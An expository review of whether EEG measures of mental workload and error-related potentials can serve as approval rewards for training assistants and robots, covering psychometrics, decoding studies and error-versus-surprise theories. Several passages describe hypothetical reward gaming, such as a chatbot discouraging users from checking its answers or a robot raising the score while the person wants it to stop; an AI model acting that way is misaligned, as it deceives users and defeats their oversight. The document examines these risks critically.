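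Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, take seriously the operational view that a scale can be useful without measuring a single attribute. They do so because different measures of mental workload often diverge, which casts doubt on whether workload is a single thing. They compare workload questionnaires to a quality-of-life scale that adds up answers about health, social support and satisfaction with work. These have no common underlying attribute, but the total might still predict suicide risk, which would give a doctor good reason to use it. Workload questionnaires have similarly helped engineers improve aircraft. Matthews and colleagues do not treat operational measurement as the only option, and also explore ways to develop a better theory of workload.

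The most impressive support for measurement without a theory comes from neuroforecasting, which uses the brain activity of a small group to predict the behaviour of a larger population. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people with fMRI as they decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted the participants' own choices. Nucleus accumbens activity also forecast which projects would succeed on the website weeks later, but the participants' choices and ratings did not. A second study found the same pattern.

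In *A Neural Predictor of Cultural Popularity*, Berns and Moore (2012) obtained a similar result with music. They scanned 27 adolescents listening to clips of songs by little-known artists, then added up each song's sales over the next three years. Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, predicted a song's sales, but how much the adolescents said they liked the song did not.

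These studies show that a brain signal can contain useful information missing from people's own reports. They also avoid the criterion dilemma, because sales and funding do not depend on the participants' ratings. But purchases can reflect "wanting" rather than approval, and neither study tested whether the signal predicts people's considered judgements.

Calling the score "approval" does not fill this gap. Richter and Slade make a similar point about researchers who define effort as the activity of certain nerves that act on the heart. This definition removes the need to validate the measure, but it also makes the word "effort" redundant and the findings meaningless to anyone who understands effort differently. If approval is just the EEG score, a robot that raises the score has increased approval by definition, even if the person watching wants it to stop.

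Without a theory, a correlation between a signal and an outcome supports predictions only under the conditions in which researchers observed it. Cronbach and Meehl accept that a psychologist could use test X to predict sweaty palms after a failed exam without mentioning anxiety. But a counsellor usually has to predict what someone will do in a situation that nobody has studied, which requires an idea of what the test measures.

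Matthews and colleagues give an example of how theory helps. Suppose engineers find that operators start to make mistakes when a control panel has more than a certain number of gauges. If people have one general pool of attention, the limit should apply to any similar display. If sight and hearing draw on separate pools, the engineers could exceed the limit by turning some of the gauges into sounds. The engineers cannot tell from the original data which prediction is right, because every gauge was visual.

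The crowdfunding forecasts have the same limitation. The people who wrote the funding appeals had never seen the scans and were not trying to increase activity in the nucleus accumbens. If they had repeatedly rewritten their appeals to increase it, the earlier results would not show whether that activity still predicted funding. A policy trained on a brain signal makes the same kind of revisions, changing its behaviour in whatever way raises the score.

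## Mental workload read from EEG

Mental workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited mental capacity. A designer who trained an assistant on EEG readings of workload would normally reward low readings, assuming that people want machines to make their work easier. The designer would then be inferring workload from the EEG and approval from low workload.

### What workload is

When an air traffic controller has ten aircraft on the screen, their number and speed make up the task demand, which is the same for any controller. Workload also depends on the person, since ten aircraft may take up nearly all of a trainee's capacity but only half of a veteran's. Effort is the capacity the controller uses, and it can fall as demand rises if the controller gives up. Engagement is absorption in the task, which an easy task can also produce. Fatigue builds up over the shift, and stress is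 a reaction to threat or pressure, such as a near miss. On a busy day all of these may rise together, which makes it hard to tell which of them a sensor has picked up.

Researchers do not agree on what mental workload includes. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite a review that found 68 definitions. Some focus on the demands of the task, others on the person's effort or the resulting performance, and most of the highly cited ones combine all three.

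The standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), also combines them. After a task, the person rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, the person also chooses which scale in each possible pair mattered more, and these choices set each scale's weight in the total. A total of 60 out of 100 could therefore come from a hard problem that the person enjoyed or from an easy one with a frustrating interface.

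The NASA-TLX workload questionnaire came out of aerospace research in the 1970s and 1980s, but software researchers now use it widely. When Babaei and colleagues compared it with a newer questionnaire on a typical computer task, they found little evidence that the two agreed or that either was sensitive to the differences software designers care about. NASA-TLX is still a common criterion for EEG measures of workload. Wong, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Region-Level EEG Contributions to Cognitive Workload Prediction*, used several public datasets whose workload labels all came from NASA-TLX ratings. A decoder trained on such labels learns to predict the questionnaire score, with its flaws.

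### From brain waves to a workload score

To compute a workload index, software cuts the EEG into short windows, often a second or two long, and calculates the power, or strength, of each frequency band in each window. It then averages each band's power over a group of electrodes and combines the bands into the index.

*An Evaluation of the EEG Alpha-to-Theta and Theta-to-Alpha Band Ratios* (Raufi and Longo, 2022) gives the usual explanation of why frontal theta power divided by parietal alpha power should rise with mental workload. Theta power at the front of the head tends to rise when a task gets harder or requires long concentration, while alpha power over the parietal area, toward the back of the head, tends to fall. Another common formula, the engagement index, is beta/(alpha + theta), where beta is faster activity at roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second. Researchers have used it to study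 engagement, attention and mental effort.

The invented figures below show how the indices can diverge. For simplicity, they use a single power value for each band.

| | Theta | Alpha | Beta | Theta/alpha | Beta/(alpha + theta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Harder task | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Easy task, tired person | 6 | 12 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The harder task doubles the theta/alpha ratio but does not change the engagement index, because theta gains exactly what alpha loses. The third row reflects a finding Raufi and Longo cite, that fatigue raises both theta and alpha. Someone looking only at theta could not tell a harder task from fatigue. The ratio avoids this mistake only if fatigue raises both bands by the same proportion.

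Raufi and Longo tested the ratios on recordings from 48 people at rest and during a multitasking test. Classifiers using features of the ratios predicted with high accuracy whether people had rated their workload high or low. This was a fairly easy comparison, though, because resting differs from multitasking in many ways besides workload. An assistant would have to detect the much smaller difference between two versions of the same answer.

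### Sensitive measures that disagree

If workload is a single thing, different measures of it should rise and fall together. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, tested this with 150 people who operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. In four scenarios, they had to detect threats, changes, or both at once. The team recorded EEG, heart activity, eye movements, and the oxygen level (fNIRS) and flow speed (ultrasound) of blood in the brain, and asked participants to rate their workload.

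Individually, the measures were reliable, and several responded to differences in demand between the scenarios. Two of them, the length of time the eyes rested on one spot and an EEG-based index of task load, could distinguish doing one task from doing two. Several others could distinguish between the two single tasks but were less sensitive to the addition of a second task.

The team then looked for a general factor, a single underlying quantity that would explain why the measures correlate. They did not find one, because the ratings and the readings from the five sensors were largely independent of one another. When they analysed how much each measure changed between low and high workload, they found signs of a narrower factor that might represent effort, linking heart rate variability (the variation in the time between heartbeats) with oxygen in the frontal cortex.

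Measures can all respond to demand and still be unrelated to each other. Suppose ten operators move from an easy scenario to a hard one. Theta power rises sharply in five of them and stays level in the rest, while heart rate variability drops sharply only in the other five. Both averages change as expected, but every operator who looks overloaded on one measure looks fine on the other. The 2015 paper therefore urges particular caution about readings from an individual operator, which are the kind an assistant relies on when it learns from its own user.

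Physiological measures can move in the opposite direction from people's workload ratings, which is worse than being unrelated to them. Researchers usually take low heart rate variability and high beta power as signs of high workload. In their 2019 paper on workload scales, Matthews and colleagues discuss four simulation studies in settings that included nuclear power plant control and unmanned vehicles. Harder tasks raised people's workload ratings in every study, but the physiological pattern differed each time. Some demands raised heart rate variability and lowered beta power, and others did the opposite. A beta-based reward chosen in one of these settings could therefore favour the more demanding behaviour in another.

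The theta and alpha indices have the same problem. Feltman, Vogl and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring aviator workload using EEG*, had eight US Army pilots fly a Black Hawk helicopter simulator and adjusted the difficult flights to each pilot's limits. The pilots rated these flights as more demanding, and their frontal theta power rose as predicted. But frontal alpha power rose and the engagement index fell, the opposite of what the team had expected. Other researchers associate increases in both theta and alpha with fatigue.

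In *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 30 people doing a screen-monitoring task. Those who reported higher workload on NASA-TLX had lower frontal theta power during parts of the task, and lower alpha power. The team did not vary the workload experimentally, so the people with low theta may have differed from the others in some other way. Even so, a decoder that treated high theta as high workload would have tended to rank the participants in the wrong order.

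### Comparing a person with themselves

A defender of workload signals could reply that much of this evidence compares different people, whereas a training algorithm needs to know which of two actions places more load on the same person. Matthews and colleagues accept that the evidence for agreement between measures may be stronger when researchers follow the same person across conditions. In one driving simulator study, workload ratings tracked how often drivers moved the steering wheel. But Matthews and colleagues add that such results do not readily support a single workload factor that applies to all people and tasks.

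Even agreement within one person on one task, which might be enough to train an assistant with a narrow job, is not guaranteed. The helicopter experiment also compared pilots with themselves, and two of its measures still moved the wrong way. Tailoring the decoder to the person does not guarantee agreement either. Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation*, trained a separate model for each participant in a study of charts and spatial puzzles, but the estimates diverged from both task difficulty and participants' own reports.

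Yim and colleagues suggest that the EEG may have captured effort that people were unaware of making. That is possible, but a decoder that measured workload badly would also disagree with self-reports. Researchers could test the suggestion by checking whether people with high EEG scores and low self-ratings respond more slowly to an unexpected second task.

Apparent agreement between EEG and workload ratings can be due to chance. In a preliminary experiment, Yim and colleagues ranked four men by theta power and by NASA-TLX score. The two rankings matched perfectly in four of more than a hundred combinations of task and electrode site. But two random rankings of four people match one time in 24, so chance alone would produce about five perfect matches. Yim and colleagues reasonably concluded that the association was inconsistent.

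### New tasks, days and people

Most workload decoders perform best under the conditions they were trained in. *An EEG-based mental workload estimator trained on working memory task* (Ke, Qi and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier experiment by Baldwin and Penaranda in which classifiers were 87.1% accurate on the task they were trained on but 44.8% accurate on a different task, where guessing would have given 50%.

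Ke and colleagues tried to fix this with recordings from 17 students. The students first did memory tasks, in which they said whether each letter or location matched the one shown a certain number of steps earlier. They then did a more complex task that involved several activities at once. The team measured the power of seven frequency bands at 30 electrodes, which gave 210 features. A model trained on these features from the memory tasks predicted the difficulty of the complex task no better than chance.

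The team then searched for the features that transferred best. Using only those features raised the correlation between predicted and actual difficulty to about 0.74 on the data used for the search and 0.60 on held-out data. Some EEG features therefore respond to demand in both kinds of task. However, the search relied on recordings from the complex task with known difficulty levels, and an assistant helping someone with an unfamiliar job would have no such recordings. The held-out data also came from the same students doing the same task.

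Transfer fails partly because different tasks use different brain networks, and the hard version of one task may be easier than the easy version of another. The EEG also drifts with fatigue and the time of day, so a decoder trained on Monday morning may misread the same person on Thursday afternoon. Ke and colleagues point out that most earlier studies had trained and tested their decoders on the same person, doing the same task at the same time. High accuracy in those studies is weak evidence of how a decoder would perform over weeks of ordinary use.

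*EEG Foundation Challenge* (Aristimunha, Truong and colleagues, 2025) launched a competition to decode EEG from new people and new tasks without further training, using recordings from more than 3,000 children and young adults. It reports that models still typically learn from a few people doing a single task. *Zero-Shot Neural Priors for Generalizable Cross-Subject and Cross-Task EEG Decoding* (2026) reports that such models rarely work well on new people, so each user has to go through a burdensome calibration.

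*ProtoGIB-Workload* (August 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that a model can learn patterns of connection between electrodes that are peculiar to the people in its training data and have little to do with workload. Its method encourages the model to find similar patterns in different people at the same level of workload. On three datasets, one of them from air traffic controllers, the researchers tested the model on each person after training it on all the others. The method improved the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by an average of 5.15% over earlier methods. Transfer to new people is improving, but a gain of this size does not close a gap like the one Baldwin and Penaranda found between tasks.

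### Eyes, muscles and time on task

Wong and colleagues found that models using only frontal electrodes ranked higher than models using the whole scalp when tested on new people. Electrodes at the back of the head were less consistently useful. This fits the theory that frontal theta reflects workload, but frontal electrodes are also closest to the eyes. The filtering that Wong and colleagues describe removes slow drift, mains interference and high-frequency muscle activity. Signals from blinks and eye movements fall largely within the frequencies it keeps, so they may account for some of the frontal advantage.

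Eye movements also vary with the task. People look around more when a display is crowded and may blink less when they concentrate. In the unmanned vehicle experiment, how long the eyes rested on one spot was one of the two best indicators of a second task. A decoder that picked up eye movements from the EEG could therefore predict workload well without using any brain activity. A decoder can use muscle tension in the same way.

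Researchers limit this contamination in several ways. Ke and colleagues discarded stretches of EEG above 80 microvolts, which usually come from blinks or movement. Yim and colleagues kept the answer buttons in one place on the screen so that participants would move their eyes and hands less. They also used independent component analysis, as did Raufi and Longo. This method separates a recording into sources, and software then removes the sources that look like blinks or muscle activity and rebuilds the signal from the rest. The separation is imperfect, particularly with few electrodes, and someone using an assistant at home will move more than a participant in a laboratory.

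A designer can check for this problem by training a second decoder on eye and muscle recordings alone. If it predicts workload as well as the EEG decoder does, the EEG score may reflect little brain activity. This matters when a system is trained on the score, because an assistant could earn more reward by showing less on the screen, even if the user needed the information it left out.

Time on task can also be confused with workload. If the hard trials in an experiment always come last, participants are more tired during them, and a decoder can learn to detect tiredness rather than workload. Randomising the order solves this in the laboratory, but tasks in a working day don't come in random order. An assistant used every evening might receive low rewards for its behaviour then because the person is tired.

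Earlier demands can also affect the current reading. Feltman and colleagues cite an experiment in which gamma activity, which is faster than beta, took about 10 seconds to settle after a task became harder but about 45 seconds after it became easier. Theta responded quickly in both directions. If an assistant simplified a task and the decoder relied on gamma, the first half-minute of readings would still partly reflect the harder version. The training algorithm could then attribute the high load to the simplification, even though the simplification had reduced it.

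### From low workload to approval

Even a perfect workload meter would not settle the second inference, from workload to approval. If someone asks a chatbot to explain a loan contract while an EEG cap measures their workload, the same reading could come from very different situations.

| What is happening | Workload | Does the person approve? |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is clear and correct | Low | Yes |
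| The person is bored by a long preamble | Low | Probably not |
| The person has stopped reading | Low | They have not formed a judgement |
| The person accepts a wrong explanation without checking it | Low | Yes, until they find the mistake |
| The explanation is confusing | High | No |
| The explanation raises a difficult question that the person is glad to consider | High | Yes |

A reward for low workload would treat the first four cases alike and penalise the last two equally, though the person dislikes one of those two and welcomes the other. The wrong explanation is the most worrying case. Checking an answer takes effort, so a chatbot that discouraged people from checking would lower their workload and raise its reward.

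Low workload is somewhat connected to what people like. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which users preferred automated AI help because it seemed easier and took less effort, even though it benefited their thinking less. These users may have approved of the help in the moment without giving informed approval.

High workload is not reliably unpleasant or harmful. Matthews and colleagues note that workload and performance can rise together when a task is challenging and enjoyable, as in some video games. They also list ten performance measures from studies of demanding tasks, only four of which were significantly worse when overall NASA-TLX scores were higher. A system that made every task as easy as possible might remove the challenge that people wanted.

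Workload can be a sensible target when the designer wants to prevent overload. Ke and colleagues cite simulations in which a system took over some of an operator's tasks when physiological measures indicated high workload, which improved performance and reduced the workload that operators reported. A rough measure of workload may be good enough for deciding when to offer help, but the designer still has to ask operators whether they think the system helped in the right way.

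### The essay-writing study

People can interpret a low reading very differently, as a widely discussed experiment illustrates. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from 54 people as they wrote short essays. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine, and the rest used no tools. Each person wrote under the same condition for three sessions. Eighteen returned for a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

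Kosmyna and colleagues measured connectivity, or how strongly the signals at different electrodes are statistically related. It was strongest in people who wrote essays without tools, intermediate in those who used a search engine, and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. The researchers interpreted the weak connectivity as reduced cognitive engagement and warned of possible harm to learning. Someone designing a chatbot to minimise workload could conclude from the same recordings that the chatbot was working as intended.

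In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna cautions against treating connectivity as good or bad in itself, because more brain activity could mean deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or cognitive overload. An assistant should respond differently to each, perhaps by staying out of the way during deep engagement and stepping in during overload. According to the project's website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the team did not examine changes in frequency band power, so the experiment does not directly test indices such as theta/alpha.

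Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, question whether connectivity was lower in the ChatGPT group. They estimate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The original team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without making clear how it chose them or corrected for their number. It also counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, but a group with fewer such connections does not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. In the beta band, the same counting method seems to favour the ChatGPT group over the group without tools.

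Stanković and colleagues argue that even if the difference is real, it need not reflect lower engagement. The ChatGPT group may have shifted their attention differently, used another strategy or been less motivated. Engagement also includes emotional involvement and persistence, and a chatbot might increase both by making the work less frustrating.

The participants' satisfaction ratings are the study's closest measure of approval. In the first session, people who wrote without tools were less satisfied than the other two groups, which is consistent with people preferring lower workload. Their satisfaction rose in later sessions but never reached that of the search engine group, although the paper's discussion describes the group without tools as more satisfied. The ratings don't show whether participants approved of ChatGPT's help, since someone can be satisfied with a finished essay and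 still regret how they produced it.

In the fourth session, connectivity increased when people who had been writing without tools switched to the chatbot. The neuroscientist Adam Green told Scientific American that this was the opposite of what one might expect. Only 18 people took part, and they were returning to topics they had already written about, so familiarity may explain some of the change. But if the result holds up, the same chatbot could receive a high reward from a new user and a low one from someone who had already thought the subject through.

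A follow-up project, MIT Media Lab's *Comparing Interaction Strategies for AI systems in a Learning Context*, examines whether unrestricted access to AI lets students bypass the effort that learning requires or makes learning more efficient. It compares designs including an ordinary chatbot and one that gives hints but withholds final answers. An EEG index of effort could fall whether students are bypassing necessary effort or learning more efficiently, so distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as what students can later do without help.

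## Error-related potentials and the difference between error and surprise

An error-related potential (ErrP) seems a more promising sign of disapproval than a workload score because it follows a particular event, usually a mistake. But people's brains also respond to events that are merely unexpected. A robot arm that finds a better route around a table may surprise the person watching without having made an error. A reward that penalised surprising moves as well as errors, such as dropping a can, would discourage that improvement too.

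### The parts of the waveform

In the classic experiment, people press one of two keys as fast as they can. When someone presses the wrong key, the voltage at the front and centre of the scalp dips within a tenth of a second. Researchers call this dip the error-related negativity. A larger positive wave, the error positivity, follows 200 to 500 milliseconds after the mistake. *Prediction of cognitive conflict during unexpected robot behavior* (John, Singh and colleagues, 2024) links this positive wave to the person's awareness of the error.

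People playing a guessing game cannot know that they were wrong until they get feedback. About 200 to 350 milliseconds after the feedback, their EEG shows a dip called the feedback-related negativity. Errors also strengthen midfrontal theta, which is activity over the middle of the frontal scalp in the same frequency band that workload indices use.

| Setting | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
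| Own response | A typist hits the wrong key | A dip within 100 milliseconds, then the error positivity |
| Feedback | A screen shows that a guess was wrong | A dip at 200 to 350 milliseconds |
| Observation | A person watches a cursor move away from its target | A similar dip, usually smaller |
| Interaction | A robot arm that the person is guiding stops without warning | A dip between 100 and 350 milliseconds, then a positive wave |

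The error-related negativity comes so early because people can tell from their own movements that they have made an error. Someone watching a robot has to see the error first, so a robot can learn only from the later responses. *Altered Reward Processing in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* (Vahedi, Bahic and colleagues, 2025) summarises research in which these responses were usually smaller for other people's outcomes than for one's own, and differed less between good and bad outcomes. In one study it cites, the response reflected how far a result departed from expectation only when the result was the participant's own.

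When a person and a robot share a task, the person may respond to their own mistakes as well as the robot's. *Brain computer interface to distinguish between self and other related errors* (Dimova-Edeleva, Ehrlich and Cheng, 2022) considers ambiguous events in shared tasks and whom the human partner holds responsible for them. If the decoder cannot distinguish the two kinds of error, a person who fumbles a handover could produce an ErrP and the robot would lose the reward.

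### Worse than expected

Holroyd and Coles (2002) proposed the most influential explanation of these responses in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*. In their theory, the brain continually predicts how well things will turn out, and when they turn out worse than predicted, neurons that release dopamine briefly fire less. This drop affects the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, where it produces the negativity and helps the person adjust their behaviour. The brain detects the worse outcome from the movement itself after a wrong key press, and from the feedback in a guessing game.

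The quantity involved is a prediction error, δ = outcome − expected outcome, much like the error the TAMER system uses to correct its predictions of a trainer's feedback. A negative δ means the outcome was worse than expected. This makes ErrPs attractive as a training signal, since the brain would already be computing something like a reward.

Even if the theory is right, the response depends on expectations as well as on how bad the outcome is. If a robot's success counts as 1 and its failure as 0, a failure gives a prediction error (δ) of −0.9 for someone who expects the robot to succeed nine times in ten, but only −0.2 for someone who expects it to succeed twice in ten. Both people may disapprove equally, but the second person's prediction error is less than a quarter the size of the first's.

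People can also revise their expectations in the middle of an action. In *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* (2021), Frömer, Nassar and colleagues asked 40 people to learn how long to wait before pressing a button. After each press, participants predicted how far off they had been and rated their confidence before seeing the result. Their EEG responses to the result depended on how accurate and confident their predictions had been. Frömer and colleagues argue that feedback should produce little further response when it confirms an error the person has already foreseen. Someone who sees a robot arm heading for a bottle may therefore respond before the collision, and a decoder that examines only the half-second after it could miss the response.

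### Any violated expectation

The main rival explanation is that any unexpected outcome, good or bad, produces the response. *Medial prefrontal cortex as an action-outcome predictor* (Alexander and Brown, 2011) presents a model in which the region that Holroyd and Coles emphasise compares what happened with what was likely to happen, whether or not the outcome is welcome.

Most experiments cannot separate the two explanations because they use only wins and missed wins, and a missed win is both worse than expected and less than expected. Huang and Yu (2014) added losses in *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error*. Their 15 participants saw a pie chart of the odds on each trial, followed by the outcome. On some trials they could win money or nothing, and on others they could lose money or nothing. The chance of winning or losing money was either 70% or 30%.

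The table shows what different explanations predict for a possible loss of 20 yuan. If the chance of losing is 70%, the expected outcome is −14 yuan. Escaping the loss is then 14 yuan better than expected, but the size of the outcome, ignoring whether it is a gain or a loss, is 14 yuan smaller than expected.

| Chance of loss | Outcome | Better or worse than expected | Size of the surprise | More or less than expected |
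|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Loss | −6 | 6 | +6 |
| 70% | No loss | +14 | 14 | −14 |
| 30% | Loss | −14 | 14 | +14 |
| 30% | No loss | +6 | 6 | −6 |

Huang and Yu found that the voltage was lower after an escaped loss than after a loss, just as it was lower after a missed win than after a win. The gap was larger for losses, at 2.4 microvolts compared with 1.1 for wins. If the negativity signaled an outcome worse than expected, it would have been stronger after losses than after escaped losses. Huang and Yu concluded that the response reflects whether an outcome is "more or less than expected", not whether it is better or worse.

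Rarity also affected the voltage, which was about 1.3 microvolts lower for uncommon outcomes than for common ones. Participants rated the uncommon outcomes as more surprising. None of the columns in the table predicts both results. The size of the surprise explains the effect of rarity, but it is the same on average for losses and escaped losses. The "more or less" explanation accounts for the escaped losses, but its predictions for rare outcomes cancel out. The response therefore seems to have at least two causes, neither of which is how bad the outcome was.

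The experiment was small, and participants pressed a key to identify each outcome, so preparing to press the key may have affected the EEG. They also made no choices that could have been wrong. The design can show that good news sometimes produces a stronger negativity than bad news, but not how people respond to an agent's mistakes. Huang and Yu cite similar evidence from a study with painful shocks, in which people's responses were more negative when they were spared an expected shock than when they received an unexpected one.

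### Errors and rare pictures

Holroyd, Pakzad-Vaezi and Krigolson (2008) later found evidence that complicates the original theory. In *The feedback correct-related positivity*, they asked 12 people to do two tasks with pictures of fruit. In one, participants counted a picture that appeared on an eighth of trials. In the other, they tried to press a button after exactly one second, and a picture showed whether they had succeeded. The researchers concluded that the negativity after bad news was the same response that followed the rare picture, and that good news added a positive deflection that offset the negativity.

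This result is partly encouraging for someone training a robot, because a decoder that separates correct actions from errors might be detecting a response to success. But a neutral event, such as the robot pausing to recalibrate, might lack the positive deflection, and the decoder might then classify it as an error.

*Surprise and Error* (Wessel, Danielmeier and colleagues, 2012) compared errors with surprises more directly. Nineteen people identified the middle letter in a row of five by pressing a key. A triangle normally appeared just after the key press, whether or not the answer was right. After some correct answers, a picture of an everyday object or animal appeared instead. The software matched the frequency of these pictures to each person's error rate. On average, participants made about 53 errors and saw about 51 unexpected pictures in 424 trials.

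The team separated the EEG into independent components and selected those that accounted for the error-related negativity. The same components accounted for nearly half of the negativity that followed the pictures. In a second experiment, fMRI showed that errors and pictures both increased activity in the midcingulate cortex, the likely source of the error-related negativity. People also slowed down by a similar amount on the trial after either event. This shows that errors and surprises share much of their processing, but not all of it. The midcingulate cortex responded more strongly to errors, while visual areas and the hippocampus responded more strongly to pictures.

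Brain injuries provide evidence about causes as well as correlations. In *Lesions to the prefrontal performance-monitoring network disrupt neural processing and adaptive behaviors*, Wessel, Klein and colleagues found that patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex did not slow down after errors or novel events, while people of the same age without the damage slowed down after both.

The pictures were both novel and surprising, which are different things. *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* illustrates the difference with an unfamiliar animal at a zoo, which is novel but hardly surprising, and a familiar shirt in the fridge, which is surprising but not novel. Similarly, a robot might try a new movement when everyone expects it to experiment, or suddenly make a familiar movement at an odd moment.

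Other brain-imaging results are harder to fit to either explanation. Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, used fMRI while people received money or electric shocks. Several regions, but not the anterior cingulate cortex, responded in the same way to unexpected money and unexpected shocks. A signal for better or worse should produce opposite responses to money and shocks, but no region showed this pattern. Vahedi and colleagues still describe the meaning of the feedback-related negativity as debated.

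### When errors outnumber successes

Errors were rare in the letter task, so the response to them could have been a response to rarity. Pezzetta, Nicolardi and colleagues (2018), in *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures*, tested this explanation by making errors common. In a virtual-reality room, 25 young adults watched from a first-person perspective as an avatar reached for a glass. The avatar missed more often than it succeeded. Its errors still produced the usual error signatures, so an action does not have to be rare to produce them.

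This is the best evidence that ErrPs reflect more than surprise. The rare successes instead suppressed alpha activity more strongly, which Pezzetta and colleagues interpret as a general response to novel and infrequent events. A decoder that also used alpha activity might therefore be better at distinguishing errors from rare events.

The design rules out rarity within the experiment, but not every kind of surprise. Participants had seen hands pick up glasses all their lives, so even after many misses they may have expected each reach to end with the hand around the glass. A further experiment could test this by telling some participants that the avatar meant to touch the table beside the glass. If the response depends on the avatar's goal, the same movement should not produce it in those participants.

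*Wronger than wrong* (2017) used a similar virtual scene with small and large errors and reports that the onlooker's brain response varied with the size of the error. This could help a robot learn which mistakes are more serious. But a larger miss is usually more unexpected without necessarily being worse. A robot arm may knock over a glass if it misses by a centimetre, but not if it misses by a wide margin.

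Error and surprise can both contribute to an ErrP, so these experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Having two possible causes is still a problem when the ErrP is used as a reward, because a learning robot will produce both errors and surprises in the same session. In Richter and Slade's classification, a signal with several psychological causes cannot be used to infer any one of them directly.

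### Detecting a single response

A learning robot has to detect each ErrP from a single recording. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 articles on robots that worked with people. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%. All the experiments took place in labs, and in most of them the researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes at random on 20 to 35% of trials.

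An overall accuracy of 78% could come from a useful decoder or from one that misses most errors. If a robot errs on 30% of trials, a decoder that never detects an error is still right 70% of the time. Researchers therefore need to report both sensitivity, the share of errors that the decoder detects, and specificity, the share of correct actions that it does not flag as errors.

A system can perform well overall even when it detects ErrPs poorly, so its performance is not evidence of good detection. In one experiment in the review, a robot chose where to drill, and a person could correct it with ErrPs and hand gestures, which the system read from muscle activity. The system reached 97.3% of the correct targets, although ErrP detection averaged only about 54% in the two people tested.

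ErrP decoders transfer to new conditions better than the workload decoders that Baldwin and Penaranda tested. *A deep neural network and transfer learning combined method for cross-task classification* (Ren, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) used public recordings from 24 people who watched a moving cursor or used one of two typing systems controlled by brain signals or gaze. The team trained a neural network on some tasks and adjusted it with a small amount of data from a new one, on which it was then about 78% accurate. Accuracy was 78.7% within a session, 77.0% across sessions and 71.8% on people whose data the network had not seen.

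Performance thus fell more when the person changed than when the day changed, though one of the typing datasets had only one session and could not be used to compare sessions. The tasks also all involved clear errors that happened at a definite moment, such as a cursor moving away from its target or a typing system picking the wrong letter. According to the poster *Decoding Error-Related Potentials in HRI* (2025), most ErrP studies rely on binary decisions like these. A robot that hands over a tool a little too abruptly, or helps someone who wanted to do the job alone, may produce a response that is harder to detect and to place in time.

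### Overloaded and bored observers

ErrPs also change with the state of the person watching, even when the robot makes the same mistake. John and colleagues studied 24 people who guided an industrial robot arm through a simulated abrasive blasting task, which involves cleaning or reshaping a surface with pressurised air or water. While moving the arm, participants did mental arithmetic with one-, two- or three-digit numbers. On 33% of trials, the arm hit an invisible obstacle and stopped before it reached the target. The researchers limited the stops to this rate so that participants would not expect them.

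Both the negativity and the later positivity shrank as the arithmetic got harder, so the same fault produced a weaker signal. John and colleagues interpret this as reduced awareness of the error. But the screen turned black at each unexpected stop, so participants probably knew that something had happened and may have had less attention to spare for it. Part of their response may also have been to the sudden change on the screen.

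Frontal theta rose with harder arithmetic and after an unexpected stop, so a decoder that relied heavily on theta could mistake mental effort for an error response. A neural network could also predict the size of the coming response from the two seconds of EEG before the stop. A system could use such predictions to ignore the decoder while the person is overloaded, when the absence of an error response provides little evidence about the robot's behavior.

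Boredom may have a similar effect. In *Characteristics of error-related potentials during large-scale maze exploration by humans and robots*, Fuji and Natsume (2024) asked people to guide a robot through a large maze by choosing a direction at each intersection. The robot went a different way 30% of the time. Some participants became bored. In the second half of the task, the ErrPs and the accompanying theta activity were weaker, and a neural network was less accurate at detecting when the robot had not followed the person's choice.

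The experiment cannot show that boredom was the cause, because participants in the second half were also more tired and had learned that the robot often disobeyed. If the response partly reflects surprise, it should fade as disobedience becomes familiar. None of these explanations implies that participants had begun to approve of the disobedience. Yet Kim and colleagues define the reward as one minus the estimated probability of an ErrP, so a weaker response to the same disobedience would give the robot a higher reward.

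### When errors become rare

The robots in most of these experiments made far more mistakes than would be acceptable in a finished product. This matters because, by Bayes' rule, the chance that a detected error is real depends on how common errors are. The table shows how a decoder with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would perform on 1,000 actions.

| Robot's error rate | Errors detected | False alarms | Chance that a detected error is real |
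|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 2% | 16 | 196 | 8% |

If the robot makes mistakes in 2% of 1,000 actions, the decoder finds 16 of the 20 mistakes but also penalises 196 of the 980 correct actions. The reward therefore becomes less informative as the robot improves.

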